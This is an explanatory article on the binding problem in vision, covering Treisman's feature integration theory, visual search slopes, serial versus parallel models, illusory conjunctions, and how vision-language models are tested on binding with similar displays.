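# The binding problem in visual search and how it is tested in artificial vision systems

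## What the binding problem is

The binding problem is the question of how a visual system keeps track of which features belong to which object. A feature is a single property, such as red, square or tilted. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied the question for decades, and much of their evidence comes from visual search, a laboratory task in which people look for one item among many. In the last few years, computer scientists have begun to show the same kinds of displays to artificial vision systems. These systems can describe a single object well but still make mistakes when a scene contains several.

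In the standard example, one picture contains a red square and a blue circle, and another contains a blue square and a red circle. People can easily tell the pictures apart, but a list of the features in each is the same: red, blue, square, circle. The list is correct but leaves out which color belongs to which shape. A system that works from the list alone may therefore report a red circle in the first picture. Assigning a feature of one object to another in this way is called a binding error. People sometimes make such errors too, and psychologists call what they then see an illusory conjunction.

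Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, gave an early version of this example, and Velik (2012), in *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, works through an extended one. Suppose a network has six neurons, of which two respond to shape (triangle, square), two to colour (yellow, blue) and two to position (upper, lower). A yellow triangle at the top activates three neurons, which are enough to identify it. The activity becomes ambiguous only when there is a second object. Adding a blue square at the bottom activates all six neurons, but so would a blue triangle at the top with a yellow square below it, or either of two other arrangements. The position neurons don't resolve the ambiguity, because they respond to "upper" and "lower" separately from colour and shape. Position would help if the network recorded a colour *at* a place, but that is already a form of binding.

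### How much a feature list leaves open

With two colours and two shapes, there are four types of object: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. If we consider only whether each type is present in a scene, and not how many copies there are, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets of types, counting the empty scene. If the list contains all four features, which of these sets could be in the scene?

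No single type works, since one object cannot have both colours. Of the six possible pairs, two work and four fail (a red square and a red circle, for instance, leave out blue). All four sets of three types work, because each feature belongs to two of the four types, so leaving out one type never removes a feature. The full set of four also works, making seven in total.

| Set of object types | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
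|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pair | no | yes | yes | no |
| Triple | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Triple | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Triple | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Triple | no | yes | yes | yes |
| All four | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A viewer who also knows that the scene holds exactly two objects can rule out the last five rows, which leaves the first two, the pictures from the start. Counting the objects with each feature would not distinguish these pictures either, because each has one red object, one blue object, one square and one circle.

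The gap grows quickly as features are added. Velik's network has three dimensions with two values each, which gives eight types of object and 256 possible sets of those types. Of these sets, 63 lack at least one of the six features, and the other 193 all switch on the same six neurons.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, name the two kinds of record. The *feature code* is a row of ones and zeros that marks each feature as present or absent, and the *object code* does the same for each type of object. In the order of the table's columns, the first picture has the object code 1001 and the second 0110, but both have the feature code 1111. Anyone who knows the object code can work out the feature code, but not the other way round. They define binding as specifying the object code, which also lets them measure, in bits, how much of that code a network's internal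 representation holds. They require every object to have a distinct set of features. Two identical red squares would break this rule, so in practice location often serves as the feature that separates them.

Feature pairings are easier to guess in ordinary scenes than in these displays. A viewer who knows that one of two things is yellow and that one of them is a banana can usually guess that the banana is yellow, and a system could often be right this way without binding anything. This is a good reason for experimenters to use coloured shapes and letters, where any colour can go with any form and knowledge of the world does not help.

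### Whether the brain has this problem

The count above is arithmetic, but whether a brain ever works from something like a feature list is an empirical question on which researchers still disagree. The traditional argument that it does is that different populations of neurons in the visual cortex respond to colour, orientation and motion, so something has to combine their outputs. But many visual neurons respond to several features at once, and some researchers have concluded that there is nothing left to bind.

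Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies with displays in which people reliably join the wrong features. In one display, red dots drift one way and green dots the other in the middle of the screen, while the directions are reversed towards the edges. People who look near the middle can see all the red dots as moving in the direction of the central ones. They see the correct colours and motions but pair them wrongly at the edges.

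This seems to be strong evidence that human vision can pair features incorrectly, which counts against the view that it doesn't need to pair them at all. It is weaker evidence for the traditional view that colour and motion have separate systems, because neurons that code both features together might also fill in the edges of a scene from its centre. Arnold accepts that the problem may not be the one earlier researchers had in mind.

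Brain imaging complicates the objection from mixed coding. In a talk at the Vision Sciences Society's *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (2026), JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu reported that they could read both colour and form from the activity of nearly every region they examined along the ventral pathway, the part of the visual system most involved in recognising objects. But those regions generally carried information about each feature separately, not about particular combinations. Finding information about both features in the same region therefore doesn't show that the region records which colour goes with which form.

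### Other problems with the same name

Anne Treisman, the psychologist whose work shaped the field, described binding in *The Binding Problem* (1996) as tying together the information about each object and keeping it distinct from the information about others. This includes an object's parts as well as properties such as colour and shape.

The 2018 article *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision* gives a simple case of binding parts. When a T and an L appear side by side, a viewer has to work out which horizontal bar and which vertical bar belong to each letter. Both letters have one of each, so a list of bars doesn't show which ones go together, just as the list of colours didn't. Unlike with colours, the viewer also has to know how the parts are arranged, since the same two bars can make either letter. Artificial systems also make errors in binding parts.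 Huang and colleagues reproduce a case, first published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, in which a model was asked to describe one cell in a grid of figures. It described a triangle with an X inside it, merging elements from two neighbouring cells.

Huang and colleagues point out that whether something is a part, a feature or an object depends on the level of description. "Human" may be an object with the features "mammal" and "bipedal", or it may be a feature on a list that also includes "chimpanzee" and "gorilla". The logic of binding is the same at each level, but a brain or a network may not use the same mechanism at each.

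Features also need binding across time. *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* (2024) describes an experiment in which digits appear in rapid succession and the viewer has to report the red one among the grey. Viewers often name a neighbouring digit instead, combining the red of one digit with the identity of another, even though both appeared in the same place. One likely reason is that the visual system processes some features more slowly than others, so attending to the right location does not ensure that colour and shape are available at the same time. Arnold describes a related illusion, whose cause is still disputed, in which a rotating pattern changes colour halfway through each period of rotation. Each colour accompanies each direction exactly half the time, but people report that the pattern turns mostly clockwise while it is green.

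Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, distinguish the unity of consciousness from the kinds of binding described above by what would count as success. Binding colours to shapes, bars to letters or the sight of an apple to the knowledge that it is edible is *functional*, meaning that a system succeeds if it behaves as it would with the information correctly joined. *Phenomenal* binding concerns why a person has one experience that contains the whole scene rather than many small experiences side by side. They argue that a system could do functional binding one step at a time, whereas phenomenal binding requires the contents to be there together. Revonsuo, in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, likewise notes that some formulations of the binding problem don't mention consciousness. A model that gets every colour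 and shape right has succeeded at a functional task, but its answers don't settle whether it has any experience.

At the same Vision Sciences Society symposium, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that the visual system binds features in more than one way. On his account, binding features to an object helps pass information to systems outside vision, such as speech, while other forms of binding serve processes within vision. If he is right, a person could fail to report a combination of features that some part of the visual system had recorded, and any test that relies on people's reports or models' written answers would miss it.

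### The search task

In a visual search experiment, the observer reports whether a *target* is present among other items, called *distractors*. The number of items in the display is the *set size*. The display includes the target on *target-present* trials and only distractors on *target-absent* trials. Without target-absent trials, an observer could answer "yes" every time and never be wrong.

Treisman, in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, gives 1, 6 and 60 as examples of set sizes an experimenter might use. Experimenters vary the number of items because a single response time reveals little about the search. It also includes the time to see the display, make a decision and press a key. Those steps should take roughly the same time as the display grows, so a change in response time with set size is better evidence about the search itself. Experimenters also record errors, since people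 can respond faster by making more mistakes. Inferring hidden processing steps from times and errors is still indirect, and Treisman did not expect any one result to settle a hypothesis.

Visual search can test binding because an experimenter can choose distractors that together contain all the target's features. In one of Treisman's displays, the target is a green T and the distractors are green H's and T's in another colour, such as brown. The display contains green, brown, T and H whether or not the target is present, so a list of features can't distinguish the two cases, just as it couldn't distinguish the two pictures of squares and circles. If the target is instead the only green item, "green" appears on the list only when the target is present, so the list is enough to detect it.

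An observer who could count exactly could detect the target without binding. Suppose every item in a display of 30 is green, a T, or both, and the observer counts 16 green items and 15 T's. These counts add up to 31, so one item must be both. Exact counts could not, however, distinguish the two pictures in the opening example. People are very unlikely to count this way at a glance with 30 items, but it is less clear that the possibility can be ignored with only a few items, or with an artificial system that may be good at estimating totals.

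### How a vision model takes in a picture

Many of the artificial systems that researchers test are *vision-language models*, neural networks that take images and text and answer in text. They usually process the image with a *vision transformer*, which first cuts it into a grid of square patches. In a common setup, the image is 224 pixels on each side and each patch is 16, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each (16 × 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel). The network converts each patch's numbers into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an image, part of an image, or a text, and adds a code for the patch's position in the grid. The embedding of one patch is called a *spatial token*. Many vision transformers also have a *summary token*, which corresponds to no patch. It starts out identical for every image, and by the end of processing its embedding represents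 the whole image.

In between, the tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. The network uses each token's embedding to compute three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the values. The mixture goes back into the token's embedding. A typical network repeats this over a dozen or more layers, so a token that began as one corner of a red square can end up carrying information about the whole square, and perhaps about the blue circle across the picture. The term "attention" is slightly misleading here, because in psychology it usually means that a person concentrates on part of a scene at the expense of the rest, whereas a transformer computes this mixing for all its tokens at once.

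Patches help such a network with binding from the start. If a small red square fits inside one patch, its colour and shape enter the network in the same token, with a position attached. A larger object spans several patches, and the network has to determine which of them belong together. Binding is harder in the summary token, because one list of numbers has to hold the feature pairings for every object in the scene. Some models that match pictures to captions compare only one embedding of the image with one of the text, so they can use only the information kept in that single list.

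A vision-language model that answers questions usually passes on the spatial tokens instead. A small connecting network converts them into embeddings of the size the language model uses, and some designs merge neighbouring tokens to save computation. The language model receives these embeddings alongside the words of the question, and its own attention draws on both as it produces the answer one piece of text at a time. If the answer mentions a red circle where the image had a red square, the mistake may have arisen in the vision transformer, the connecting network or the language model, and the answer alone does not show which.

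## Feature search, conjunction search and the search slope

In a classic search experiment from *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) showed six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and asked them to press one key if they saw a target and another if they didn't. The distractors were always brown T's and green X's. In the *conjunction search* condition, the target was a green T, which shared its colour with the X's and its shape with the brown T's, so only the combination of the two distinguished it. In the *feature search* condition, the target was either a blue letter or an S, and people could find it by a single feature because no distractor was blue or an S. Both conditions required people to look for colour and shape, but only the conjunction search required them to know which colour went with which shape.

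Response times for the green T rose with set size in an almost perfectly straight line. The steepness of such a line, called the *search slope*, is the extra time taken per added item. Each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds (ms) when the target was present and 67.1 ms when it was absent. In the feature search, each extra letter added only 3.1 ms when the target was present. Psychologists use the term *pop-out* when people find the target about equally fast regardless of the number of distractors.

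When the target was absent, however, the feature search had a slope of 25.1 ms per letter. Treisman and Gelade suggested that people detect a unique feature automatically if it is there, but tend to look over the display before they answer "no".

With just one letter on the card, people responded to the green T in 422 ms, slightly faster than to an S (426 ms) or a blue letter (446 ms). The green T was harder to find only when the card also held letters whose features a viewer could confuse with its own. Practice did not remove this difficulty. Two people completed 1,664 trials of the conjunction search, and by the end their search times still rose in a straight line as letters were added.

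### Why a serial search predicts a ratio of two to one

Treisman and Gelade took the conjunction results as evidence of *serial processing*, in which people check the letters one at a time and stop when they find the target. On their theory, people must do this because joining an item's features requires attention.

Suppose each check takes *t* milliseconds and everything else, such as pressing the key, takes a fixed time *a*. If the target is absent, the person has to check all *n* items, so the response takes *a* + *tn*. If the target is present, it is equally likely to be at any position in the checking order. The average number of checks is (1 + 2 + … + *n*)/*n* = (*n* + 1)/2, so the average response time is *a* + *t*(*n* + 1)/2. Each additional item therefore adds *t* to the target-absent time but only *t*/2 to the target-present time.

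With 50 ms per check and 400 ms for everything else, the times are:

| Set size | Average checks, target present | Time, target present | Checks, target absent | Time, target absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 675 ms | 10 | 900 ms |
| 20 | 10.5 | 925 ms | 20 | 1,400 ms |
| 30 | 15.5 | 1,175 ms | 30 | 1,900 ms |

Ten more items add 250 ms when the target is present and 500 ms when it is absent, so the slopes are 25 and 50 ms per item. We can reverse this reasoning to estimate the time per check in the search for the green T. Doubling the target-present slope gives about 57 ms, and the target-absent slope gives 67 ms. Treisman and Gelade estimated about 60 ms per letter.

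The prediction assumes that the searcher checks items one at a time, remembers which ones they have checked, and does not give up early. Someone who picked an item at random each time, with no memory of earlier picks, would need *n* checks on average to find the target, and the target-present slope in the example would be 50 ms instead of 25.

Treisman and Gelade tested the serial account further by making each check easier or harder. This should change the slopes but leave the lines straight and the ratio near two. In the easy version, people looked for a red O among green O's and red N's, and the slopes were 20.5 ms with the target present and 39.5 ms with it absent. In the hard version, they looked for a green T among green X's and blue T's, printed in very similar green and blue inks. The slopes rose to 55.1 and 92.4 ms, and the lines stayed straight. The ratio in the hard version was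 only 1.7, but people missed about one target in five on the largest displays. This suggests they sometimes gave up before checking everything, which would have shortened their target-absent times.

Another possible explanation is that the green T is more similar to its distractors. It shares a feature with all of them, whereas a blue T or a green S shares a feature with only half. To test this, Treisman and Gelade used black ellipses that differed only in size. In one condition the target's size fell between those of the two kinds of distractor, so it was similar to both. The search was slow, and some ellipse searches took up to three seconds, but the times levelled off as the displays grew instead of rising in a straight line. This is good evidence that a search can be hard without producing the conjunction pattern, but it doesn't show that only a serial search can produce that pattern.

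### A larger data set and a range of slopes

Six people is a small sample, and later researchers collected much more data. The best-known set comes from *Reaction time distributions constrain models of visual search* (Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz, 2010). *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?* (Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2011) describes how they gathered it. There were 28 observers, with 9 or 10 in each of three tasks. Each observer completed about 4,000 trials, with 3, 6, 12 or 18 items on the screen. In the conjunction task, the target was a red vertical bar among green vertical bars and red horizontal ones.

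*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) used these data as a human benchmark and reported conjunction slopes of 9.2 ms per item when the target was present and 25.7 ms when it was absent. The next table compares them with the slopes from 1980.

| Target | Slope, target present | Slope, target absent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S (feature) | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms | 8.1 |
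| Green T among brown T's and green X's | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms | 2.3 |
| Red O, easy version | 20.5 ms | 39.5 ms | 1.9 |
| Green T, hard version | 55.1 ms | 92.4 ms | 1.7 |
| Red vertical bar (2010 data) | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms | 2.8 |

The 2010 slopes don't fit the simple serial model well. Doubling the target-present slope gives 18.4 ms per check, but the target-absent slope gives 25.7 ms. People may recheck some items before they answer "no", but the model has no step for that.

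The small size of these slopes is easier to explain. Utochkin, Khvostov and Wolfe (2020), in *Categorical grouping is not required for guided conjunction search*, describe several ways in which people might avoid checking every item, such as searching only the red ones. If half the bars are green and the searcher skips them, both slopes fall by half and the ratio stays at two. The slopes would then imply 37 to 51 ms per bar checked. So even if a search is serial, we can't calculate the time per check from its slope unless we know how many items the searcher skips.

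Researchers have sometimes treated about 10 ms per item as the border between parallel and serial search. By that rule, the 2010 conjunction search was parallel and the 1980 one was serial, although both targets differed from their distractors only in a combination of features. Search slopes have no natural gap that would separate the two types. Utochkin and colleagues note that many conjunction searches fall between pop-out, with slopes near zero, and inefficient searches such as looking for a T among L's, with slopes of 20 to 35 ms per item.

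Searching for a T among L's is a useful comparison because colour doesn't help and the searcher has to bind the parts of each letter. The 2010 data set includes a similar task, in which people looked for a 2 among 5's, with the digits drawn as on a digital clock. Palmer and colleagues report that slopes for this task typically range from 30 to 60 ms per item. Both tasks tend to produce steeper slopes than searches for combinations of colour and orientation.

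Some searches also become easier or harder when the target and distractors swap roles, an effect called *search asymmetry*. People find a tilted bar among vertical ones efficiently, but a vertical bar among tilted ones much less efficiently. The difference between the two kinds of bar can't explain this effect, because it is the same in both displays. A steep slope can therefore occur even when one feature is enough to identify the target.

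### Parallel processes with the same slopes

A more basic objection is that processing all the items at once can produce the same response times as checking them in turn. Townsend (1990) argued in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that many studies claiming to distinguish the two used designs too weak to do so.

A person who processes all items at once can produce the same slopes as the serial searcher in the 50 ms example if the items share a fixed processing capacity. Items finish at random moments, and when one finishes, its share of the capacity passes to those that remain, so another item finishes every 50 ms on average. The target is equally likely to finish at any position in the order. The person can therefore answer after an average of (*n* + 1)/2 items have finished if the target is present, and after all *n* if it is absent, which gives slopes of 25 and 50 ms per item. If the serial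 searcher's checking times vary at random in the same way, the two searches also have identical distributions of response times.

A mix of serial and parallel processing can also produce these slopes. Pashler (1987) proposed that people search a large display group by group, processing the items within each group in parallel. If a group of eight letters takes 400 ms, the slopes for large displays will again be about 25 ms per letter when the target is present and 50 ms when it is absent.

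In *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search*, Thornton and Gilden (2007) tested whether searches are serial or parallel by using displays that could contain several targets. People saw one, two or four items and reported whether any of them was a target. The most informative displays contained only targets. A serial searcher will always find a target on the first check, so the number of items shouldn't affect response time. A parallel searcher should usually respond faster to four targets than to one, because it can answer "yes" as soon as it recognizes any one of them.

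The results from 29 search tasks were harder to interpret than this logic suggests. In the easier tasks, people rejected four distractors faster than they rejected one, which neither kind of standard model predicts. Thornton and Gilden concluded that people were accepting weaker evidence on larger displays and missing more targets as a result. In a middle group of tasks that included conjunction searches, response times to all-target displays hardly changed with set size, so response times alone could not distinguish between the two kinds of model.

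Thornton and Gilden therefore simulated serial and parallel searchers and compared both the times and the errors with the human data. Most of the tasks fitted a parallel process with limited capacity, but some formed a distinct serial class, including searches for an item rotating clockwise among others rotating anticlockwise. This seems to be the best evidence that both kinds of search exist. But no display had more than four items, and Thornton and Gilden accept that search might work differently in larger displays.

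The spread of response times is another test of serial search. A serial searcher who finds the target may have made one check or many, so response times should vary more when the target is present than when it is absent. Treisman and Gelade found that the variance rose more steeply on target-present trials. Palmer and colleagues, with far more trials per person, found slightly broader distributions on target-absent trials in their conjunction task. A serial model can fit this result only if the time per check varies a great deal.

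Researchers who have modelled whole distributions disagree about whether search is serial. Sung found evidence of serial search only when targets were extremely hard to tell from distractors. The Psychonomic Society's *"Popout" and the Airbus A380* describes work by Rani Moran and colleagues, who compared a serial and a parallel model on the 2010 data and found that the serial model did better. The answer appears to depend partly on the task and partly on which version of each model researchers test. I would not infer a serial mechanism from a slope alone, even if the ratio is close to two.

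### Accuracy instead of time

Experimenters can also limit viewing time and measure accuracy. This removes some of the other reasons why larger displays take longer to search. When viewing time is unlimited, people move their eyes more on crowded displays, and crowded items can mask one another.

Eckstein (1998) controlled for these effects by always showing 12 ellipses, equally far from the centre of gaze, and drawing boxes around the relevant ones. The set size was the number of boxes. Each display lasted 100 ms, too short for an eye movement. People saw two displays in succession and chose the one with the target, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the conjunction condition, the target was a high-contrast tilted ellipse, and the distractors were high-contrast vertical ellipses and low-contrast tilted ones. Accuracy fell more steeply with set size in this condition than in either of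 two feature conditions.

Eckstein compared a serial and a parallel explanation. In the serial model, a person processes up to *k* items perfectly in 100 ms and guesses if the target is not among them. Accuracy should then be perfect up to *k* items and equal 1/2 + *k*/(2*n*) for larger displays of *n* items. If *k* is 6, for example, accuracy is 100 percent with 6 items and 75 percent with 12.

In the parallel model, a person processes all the items at once, but the visual system's response to each is noisy. Adding distractors makes it more likely that one of them will look more like the target than the target does. Conjunctions are harder because the person has to average two noisy signals for each item, one for contrast and one for orientation, and each distractor differs from the target in only one of them. Averaging halves the useful difference but reduces the noise only by a factor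 of √2. Relative to the noise, the difference between the target and each distractor is therefore smaller than in a feature search by a factor of √2.

The parallel model fitted the results of all three observers, one of whom was Eckstein, much better than the serial model. The serial model predicted too little loss with 4 items and too much with 12. Eckstein also tried a model with both noise and a serial limit. The best-fitting limit was 12 items, the whole display, for two observers and 11 for the third, so it had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that a parallel process can produce a conjunction cost, though it comes from one kind of stimulus and only three observers.

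A second method is to let people look but tell them when to answer. The experimenter signals after a delay that varies from trial to trial, then plots accuracy against the delay. This *speed–accuracy trade-off* procedure separates how quickly information builds up from how well people can eventually tell the target from the distractors. Carrasco (2006) applied it to both feature and conjunction searches.

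A serial searcher who takes 50 ms per item has checked four items after 200 ms. The chance of having reached the target is then 80 percent in a display of 5 items but only 20 percent in a display of 20, so accuracy should rise more slowly for the larger display. In a parallel search without a capacity limit, accuracy should rise at about the same rate for both displays, but level off lower for the larger one if the items are easy to confuse. *Information-Limited Parallel Processing in Difficult Heterogeneous Covert Visual Search* reports nearly identical time courses for displays of up to 12 items, which favours the parallel account. McElree and Carrasco reported in 1999 that larger displays slowed conjunction search, but they also favoured a parallel process, with limited capacity.

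Tests of artificial systems often measure accuracy because, as Wick points out, a single call to a model has no reaction time comparable to a person's. A model that answers immediately can't take longer over a crowded picture, so any difficulty has to appear in its errors. Wick considers this the closest equivalent to a person's search of a briefly shown display. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Wick counts the tokens they use as a measure of effort.

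How closely a model's accuracy matches people's depends on how long the people saw the display. In the 2010 data, people answered correctly about 98 percent of the time at every set size, because the display stayed on the screen until they answered and they could take longer when there were more items. A model whose accuracy falls from 98 to 80 percent as items are added may look unlike these people but similar to people who saw the display for 100 ms. Eckstein's results show that such a fall could come from a model that processes every item at once but can't always tell the target from the distractors.

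## Feature integration theory: attention joins features at a location

The central claim of *feature integration theory* is that people register colours, shapes and other features all over a scene at once, but can reliably join the features of one object only by attending to its location. Treisman and Gelade expected several results from the theory, including the straight lines they found for the green T. A slope can't show by itself that people check items one at a time, so the case for the theory depends heavily on evidence from other tasks.

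### Feature maps and the master map

The theory distinguishes a *dimension*, such as colour or orientation, from a *feature*, which is one value on it, such as red or vertical. In the first stage, the visual system registers each feature in its own *feature map*. The map for red is active wherever something is red, and the map for vertical wherever something is vertical. All the maps fill at the same time, without attention.

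Another map, the *master map of locations*, marks where things are. *Conjunction Search Revisited* (Treisman and Sato, 1990) describes attention as a window that opens on one area of this map at a time. The visual system follows links from that area to the feature maps, retrieves the features registered there and passes them on as one object. Treisman added the master map during the 1980s, after the original paper had described attention as the "glue" between features.

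Suppose a display has four letters, one of them the green T. If we simplify by treating each letter's shape as a single feature, the maps look like this:

| Location | Letter | Green map | Brown map | T map | X map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown T | – | active | active | – |
| 2 | Green X | active | – | – | active |
| 3 | Green T | active | – | active | – |
| 4 | Green X | active | – | – | active |

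In a feature search for a blue letter, any activity in the blue map would be enough for a "yes". The viewer would not need to know where the activity came from, and adding brown and green letters would make no difference. In the search for the green T, the green map and the T map are both active whether or not the target is there, so the viewer has to attend to one location after another. Location 1 yields brown and T, location 2 yields green and X, and only location 3 yields green and T. Search times rise with the number of letters because there are more locations to check.

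Location 3 is also the only one active in both the green map and the T map. A computer could easily find this overlap directly, but the theory assumes that the brain can relate the contents of one map to those of another only through the window of attention, so the visual system has to go through the letters one by one. This is a strong assumption, and Treisman and Sato later relaxed it.

A window that is too wide causes errors. If it takes in locations 1 and 2, it retrieves brown, green, T and X together, and the visual system may join green to T although neither letter is a green T. Treisman, Sykes and Gelade (1977) argued that people can safely spread their attention when the items differ on only one dimension, when the task doesn't depend on how features are paired, or when the items share no features that could recombine wrongly. *Perceptual Grouping and Attention in Visual Search for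 Features and for Objects* (Treisman, 1982) extended this reasoning to groups. People can check a cluster of identical distractors together, because swapping features among identical items changes nothing.

Nobody sees a shape without a colour, even away from the focus of attention, which is a difficulty for the theory. Treisman and Gelade answered that the visual system does join unattended features before a person becomes aware of them, but it does so using the person's expectations, or at random if there are none. Somebody attending to something else is therefore unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky.

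### The argument and its evidence

The argument for the theory has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The visual system registers colour, shape, motion and other dimensions separately. Dent, Allen and colleagues (2012), in *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search*, cite people who lose only colour vision, or only the ability to see motion, after brain damage. To the objection that many visual neurons respond to several features, Treisman and Sato reply that a single cell's response is ambiguous, so the useful code is probably a pattern across many cells, which could still represent each dimension separately.

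2. It registers these features everywhere at once, without attention. Pop-out supports this, and so does *texture segregation*. People easily see a boundary between two areas of a display if the items in them differ in colour or in shape, but not if they differ only in how colours and shapes combine.

3. Registering the features leaves open which of them belong together. The most direct evidence is that people sometimes see illusory conjunctions.

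4. The visual system has no other general way to record combinations. A separate detector for each one would be expensive: ten values on each of four dimensions require 40 feature detectors but 10,000 combination detectors. Another possibility is that the brain joins features that arrive at the same moment. Treisman and Sato cite a 1988 test by Keele and colleagues, who found illusory conjunctions no more often between features shown simultaneously than between features shown one after the other within 166 ms.

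5. The features of an object share a location, and attention can select a location. If this is how people join features, they should be unable to identify a conjunction without knowing where it is. Treisman and Gelade found that people identified conjunction targets only when they also located them correctly, but could identify a feature target while getting its position wrong.

*The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) describes a more direct test by Briand and Klein of the link between attention and joining. A cue drew people's attention to one side of the screen, and a pair of letters then appeared on that side or the other. People had to say whether the pair included an R. The parts of a P and a Q can recombine into an R, but those of a P and a B can't. Attending to the right place helped more with P and Q than with P and B, as the theory predicts, but only when the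 cue appeared near where the letters would be. An arrow in the centre of the screen did not have this effect, so the result may hold for only one way of directing attention.

The argument gives good reason to think that something has to join features and that attention to a location could do it. Its support for the claim that attention is *necessary* is weaker, because that claim depends on there being no other way to record combinations, and the argument rules out only two alternatives. Treisman and Gelade wrote that the theory had at first seemed implausible to them in its extreme form, but they defended it because it had correctly predicted results in several quite different tasks.

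### Illusory conjunctions

*Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, published by Treisman and Hilary Schmidt in 1982, reports five experiments on binding errors. In most of them, people saw a brief display with a black digit at each side and coloured items in between. Their main task was to report the digits, which made them spread their attention across the display. They then reported the items they had seen between the digits.

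*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of these experiments, in which people saw three coloured letters and said whether they included a particular target, such as a red N. When the target was absent but both of its features were present, as in a green N, a red X and a blue S, people wrongly reported it 35 percent of the time. When only one of its features was present, as in a green N, a brown X and a blue S, they wrongly reported it 22 percent of the time. When the target was there, they reported it 68 percent of the time.

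The comparison is designed to separate binding errors from guesses and misperceived colours. Of the five possible colours, one was the N's own, two others were in the display and two were absent. A person who guessed or misperceived the colour was therefore equally likely to choose a wrong colour that was present or one that was absent, and such mistakes should produce equally many false reports in both kinds of display. The additional 13 percentage points estimate how often people joined the red of the X to the N.

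But a person could also produce this difference without seeing a red N, by saying "yes" whenever the display seemed to contain both red and an N. To test this, Treisman and Schmidt showed people five coloured letters and asked whether any two were identical. The number of feature exchanges that could create a false match predicted people's errors, even after allowing for how many features the letters shared.

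Prinzmetal found further evidence against this kind of counting. Twelve people looked for a plus sign in displays of small circles arranged in two lines. On the key trials there was no plus, but one circle contained a vertical bar and another a horizontal bar. People reported a plus on 22 percent of trials when both bars were in the same line of circles and on 15 percent when they were in different lines, although the bars were equally far apart. With two vertical or two horizontal bars, which can't make a plus, the figures were 7 and 5 percent. Counting features can't explain why the grouping mattered. Five people also said, without being asked, that they had seen extra pluses or lines. The result complicates the theory too, because it shows that how features are joined depends on how the visual system groups a display as well as on where things are.

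Treisman and Schmidt also used displays of four shapes that differed in form, colour, size and whether they were filled in. Each display lasted about a fifth of a second, and a marker then showed which shape to report. On 18 percent of trials, people reported a shape that combined features from two of the items. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, explain that Treisman and Schmidt corrected for guessing by comparing how often people gave the marked shape a feature from another item with how often they gave it a feature that appeared nowhere in the display. When people had to report the digits, the first kind of error was more common than the second. This difference disappeared in a later experiment without the digits.

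### Memory and location as other explanations

*Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?* points out that removing the digits changed not only people's attention but also how uncertain they were about the item's location, how long they saw the display and how soon they could answer. In the version without digits, for example, Treisman and Schmidt told people in advance where the item would appear.

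The delay before answering is a particular concern because people might see each object correctly and then forget which features went together while they report the digits. This is plausible because memory for pairings is fragile. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2019) describes an experiment in which people saw coloured shapes one after another. They remembered the last shape best, and this advantage was greater for pairings of colour and shape than for either feature alone, which suggests that later items displace pairings more easily than single features.

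Treisman and Sato answer with an experiment by Grabowecky and Treisman, who asked people to report one cued item from a display. If people register colour and shape independently, the chance of getting both right should be the product of the separate chances. Someone who gets the colour right 80 percent of the time and the shape right 70 percent should get both right 56 percent of the time. If people saw whole objects, they would tend to get both right or both wrong, and the figure could be as high as 70 percent. The results were close to the product even when the cue came with no delay, so there was no sign that people had first seen whole objects and then forgotten them.

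Henderson and McClelland tested the memory explanation by changing the order of the answers. When people always reported the coloured letter before the digits, the illusory conjunctions disappeared. This fits the memory explanation, but people may also have paid less attention to the digits once they no longer had to report them first. So in another experiment, people learned which to report first only after the display had gone. Reporting the letter first still reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Forgetting probably explains some illusory conjunctions, but not all.

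Poor information about location is a more serious problem for the theory. Most studies that found illusory conjunctions placed the items close together and away from the centre of gaze, where neighbouring items interfere with each other. This interference, called *crowding*, typically occurs when the distance between two items is less than about half their distance from the centre of gaze. Henderson and McClelland cite a 1995 study by Prinzmetal, Henderson and Ivry, who found illusory conjunctions in such displays whether or not people had a second task, and whether the display lasted 150 ms or 15 seconds. A lack of attention does not easily explain errors that persist under those conditions.

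Crowding can't explain the errors Treisman and Schmidt found between items further apart, including some in which a colour crossed from one side of the screen to the other. In 1989, Cohen and Ivry used a similar task with two coloured letters and reported that illusory conjunctions mainly occurred when both letters lay between the digits, inside the area people were attending to, as the theory predicted. Henderson and McClelland repeated the experiment and found the errors again, but a closer analysis showed that the position of the second letter hardly mattered. People made more errors when the letter they had to report was just inside a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. Henderson and McClelland propose that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" over letters in that position, so that colours from elsewhere can enter what people see. If they are right, lack of attention causes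 some binding errors, but the mixed features don't all come from inside a single window of attention.

Another account also links attention to location but does not assume free-floating features. In an experiment by Vul and Rich, which Reuther and colleagues describe, people reported the colour and identity of a cued letter among several. When the cue was imprecise, errors in the two reports were uncorrelated, as if people had taken the colour from one place near the cue and the letter from another. On this view, people make binding errors when they sample from too large an area. This account explains many of the same results as Treisman's theory, and data on illusory conjunctions alone may not distinguish the two.

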